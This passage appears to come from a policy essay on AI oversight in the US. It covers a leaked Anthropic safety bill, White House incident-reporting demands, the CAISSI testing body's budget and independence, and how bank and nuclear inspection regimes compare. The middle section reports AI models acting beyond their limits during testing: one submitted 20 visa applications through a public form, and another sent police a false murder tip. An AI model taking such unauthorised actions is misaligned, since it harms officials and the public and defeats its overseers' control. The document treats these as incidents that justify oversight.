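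*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) describes Anthropic's draft bill, under which evaluators would need no licence and the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

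Requiring a court's approval would protect labs from arbitrary orders, which is a reasonable aim after the government's interruption of Fable 5. But most of the evidence of an imminent catastrophe would be inside the lab. METR had extensive access to Anthropic and still found much of the evidence open to several interpretations. A government without a comparable right to inspect would struggle to prove its case in time.

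How any federal bill would affect a lab that keeps its best model in-house depends on what triggers the bill's duties. If release triggers them, as it does for California's transparency report, they would not apply to the internal model. A power to block releases would also not affect a model the lab never planned to release.

A federal law could leave outsiders with less than they have now. Illinois lets a lab follow federal rules instead of the state's only if the federal rules require equivalent independent audits. That condition would not apply if Congress overrode the state law altogether, which it could do before the first Illinois audit.

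### Testing by the US government

The White House adopted a voluntary security framework for frontier AI in August 2026 but did not immediately publish it. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that in September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged its release. Outsiders cannot hold a lab to a framework they haven't read. President Trump then asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

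In October, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that all companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). It was responding to two incidents. Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form during testing, none of which officials processed. Philadelphia police said they had received a false tip about a murder from an Anthropic model.

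Read literally, this duty is far broader than California's because it has no threshold of deaths or damage. It would cover both the false visa applications and a repeat of the Hugging Face breach. But Curi and colleagues note that the statement left unclear what would happen to a company that failed to comply. The task force mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the labs, which may be the duty's only basis. In practice, the administration has more leverage than that suggests, because a lab that ignores it may have its next release delayed.

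The government's testing body, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. METR raised seven times CAISSI's annual budget in six months. CAISSI has no permanent director. One director lasted only days in April, and a successor resigned after a few months. CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

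Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had already cited a report in The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to that report, the Commerce Secretary had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. The accounts rely on unnamed sources and differ in detail, but both describe a shift towards White House oversight of the centre.

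### When the government decides who may check

A government that can delay a model's release also gains influence over who tests it. If outsiders need official approval to use unreleased models, as may already be the case, an administration could reject an evaluator whose conclusions it expected to dislike. An export order based on nationality, like the one that cut off foreign customers' access to Fable 5, could also exclude a foreign evaluator such as AISI.

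The federal government is not neutral, since it wants the United States to lead in AI, and a Pentagon undersecretary co-chairs the task force. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that officials could alter or mute CAISSI's findings to suit the industry. An administration with a grudge against a lab could also cite a secret test result to delay the lab's product. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out as long as CAISSI publishes nothing.

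Others think the move could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. A government tester also has advantages that METR lacks, such as classified knowledge about weapons and a superior who can delay a launch. These are good reasons to have a government tester, but they don't require the testers to answer to the people who decide on the release.

State law gives only limited protection against federal secrecy. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If such a contract barred a lab from disclosing anything about a model, California might stop receiving summaries of that model's risks. All three state laws also exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Office is more independent of the US government, but its powers probably cover only models that a lab puts on the European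 market.

### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Governments have long sent inspectors into private companies without asking permission each time. Charnock and colleagues cite precedents in banking, nuclear power, meat production and drug manufacturing, among other industries. Inspection rights under the American rules for banks and nuclear plants go much further than any in the AI laws.

Under a federal statute, 12 U.S.C. 481, the Comptroller of the Currency appoints examiners for national banks. They may examine a bank as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary, look into all of its affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank doesn't choose the examiner or the questions. An examiner at OpenAI with these powers could have asked why the company took so long to notice the attack on Hugging Face, which METR's agreement excluded.

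Under 10 C.F.R. 50.70, a nuclear plant's operator must let Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors examine its premises, records and activities, and must provide office space if asked. Inspectors stationed at the plant get the same immediate access as regular employees, once they have identified themselves and met the safety and security rules. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. This is the employee-like access that Amodei and Altman promised in September, but a plant operator cannot withdraw it.

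Bank examination reports are confidential, and even the bank may not publish its own, partly because a bad report could start a run. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, publishes most of its inspection reports and withholds sensitive security details. Confidentiality makes it easier to give an inspector complete access, because a company has less to fear from what the inspector sees. But the public then has to trust the regulator to act. Federal Reserve examiners had found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but depositors knew nothing of the findings, and the Fed's own review concluded that the examiners had not pushed hard enough to get the weaknesses fixed.

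Secret reports would be harder to justify for AI than for banks at present. Bank supervisors have standard measures of capital and liquidity and thousands of examiners who know how to apply them. AI evaluators still lack such measures, as Cotra points out, and need other researchers' help to interpret what they find.

Licensing also gives both kinds of inspector power over the companies they inspect. A national bank needs a charter to operate and a nuclear plant needs an operating licence, so a company that refuses inspection risks its business. A lab needs no licence to train a model. The closest equivalents are the filing duties in New York and Illinois, which forbid a large developer to develop a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. In Illinois, the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.
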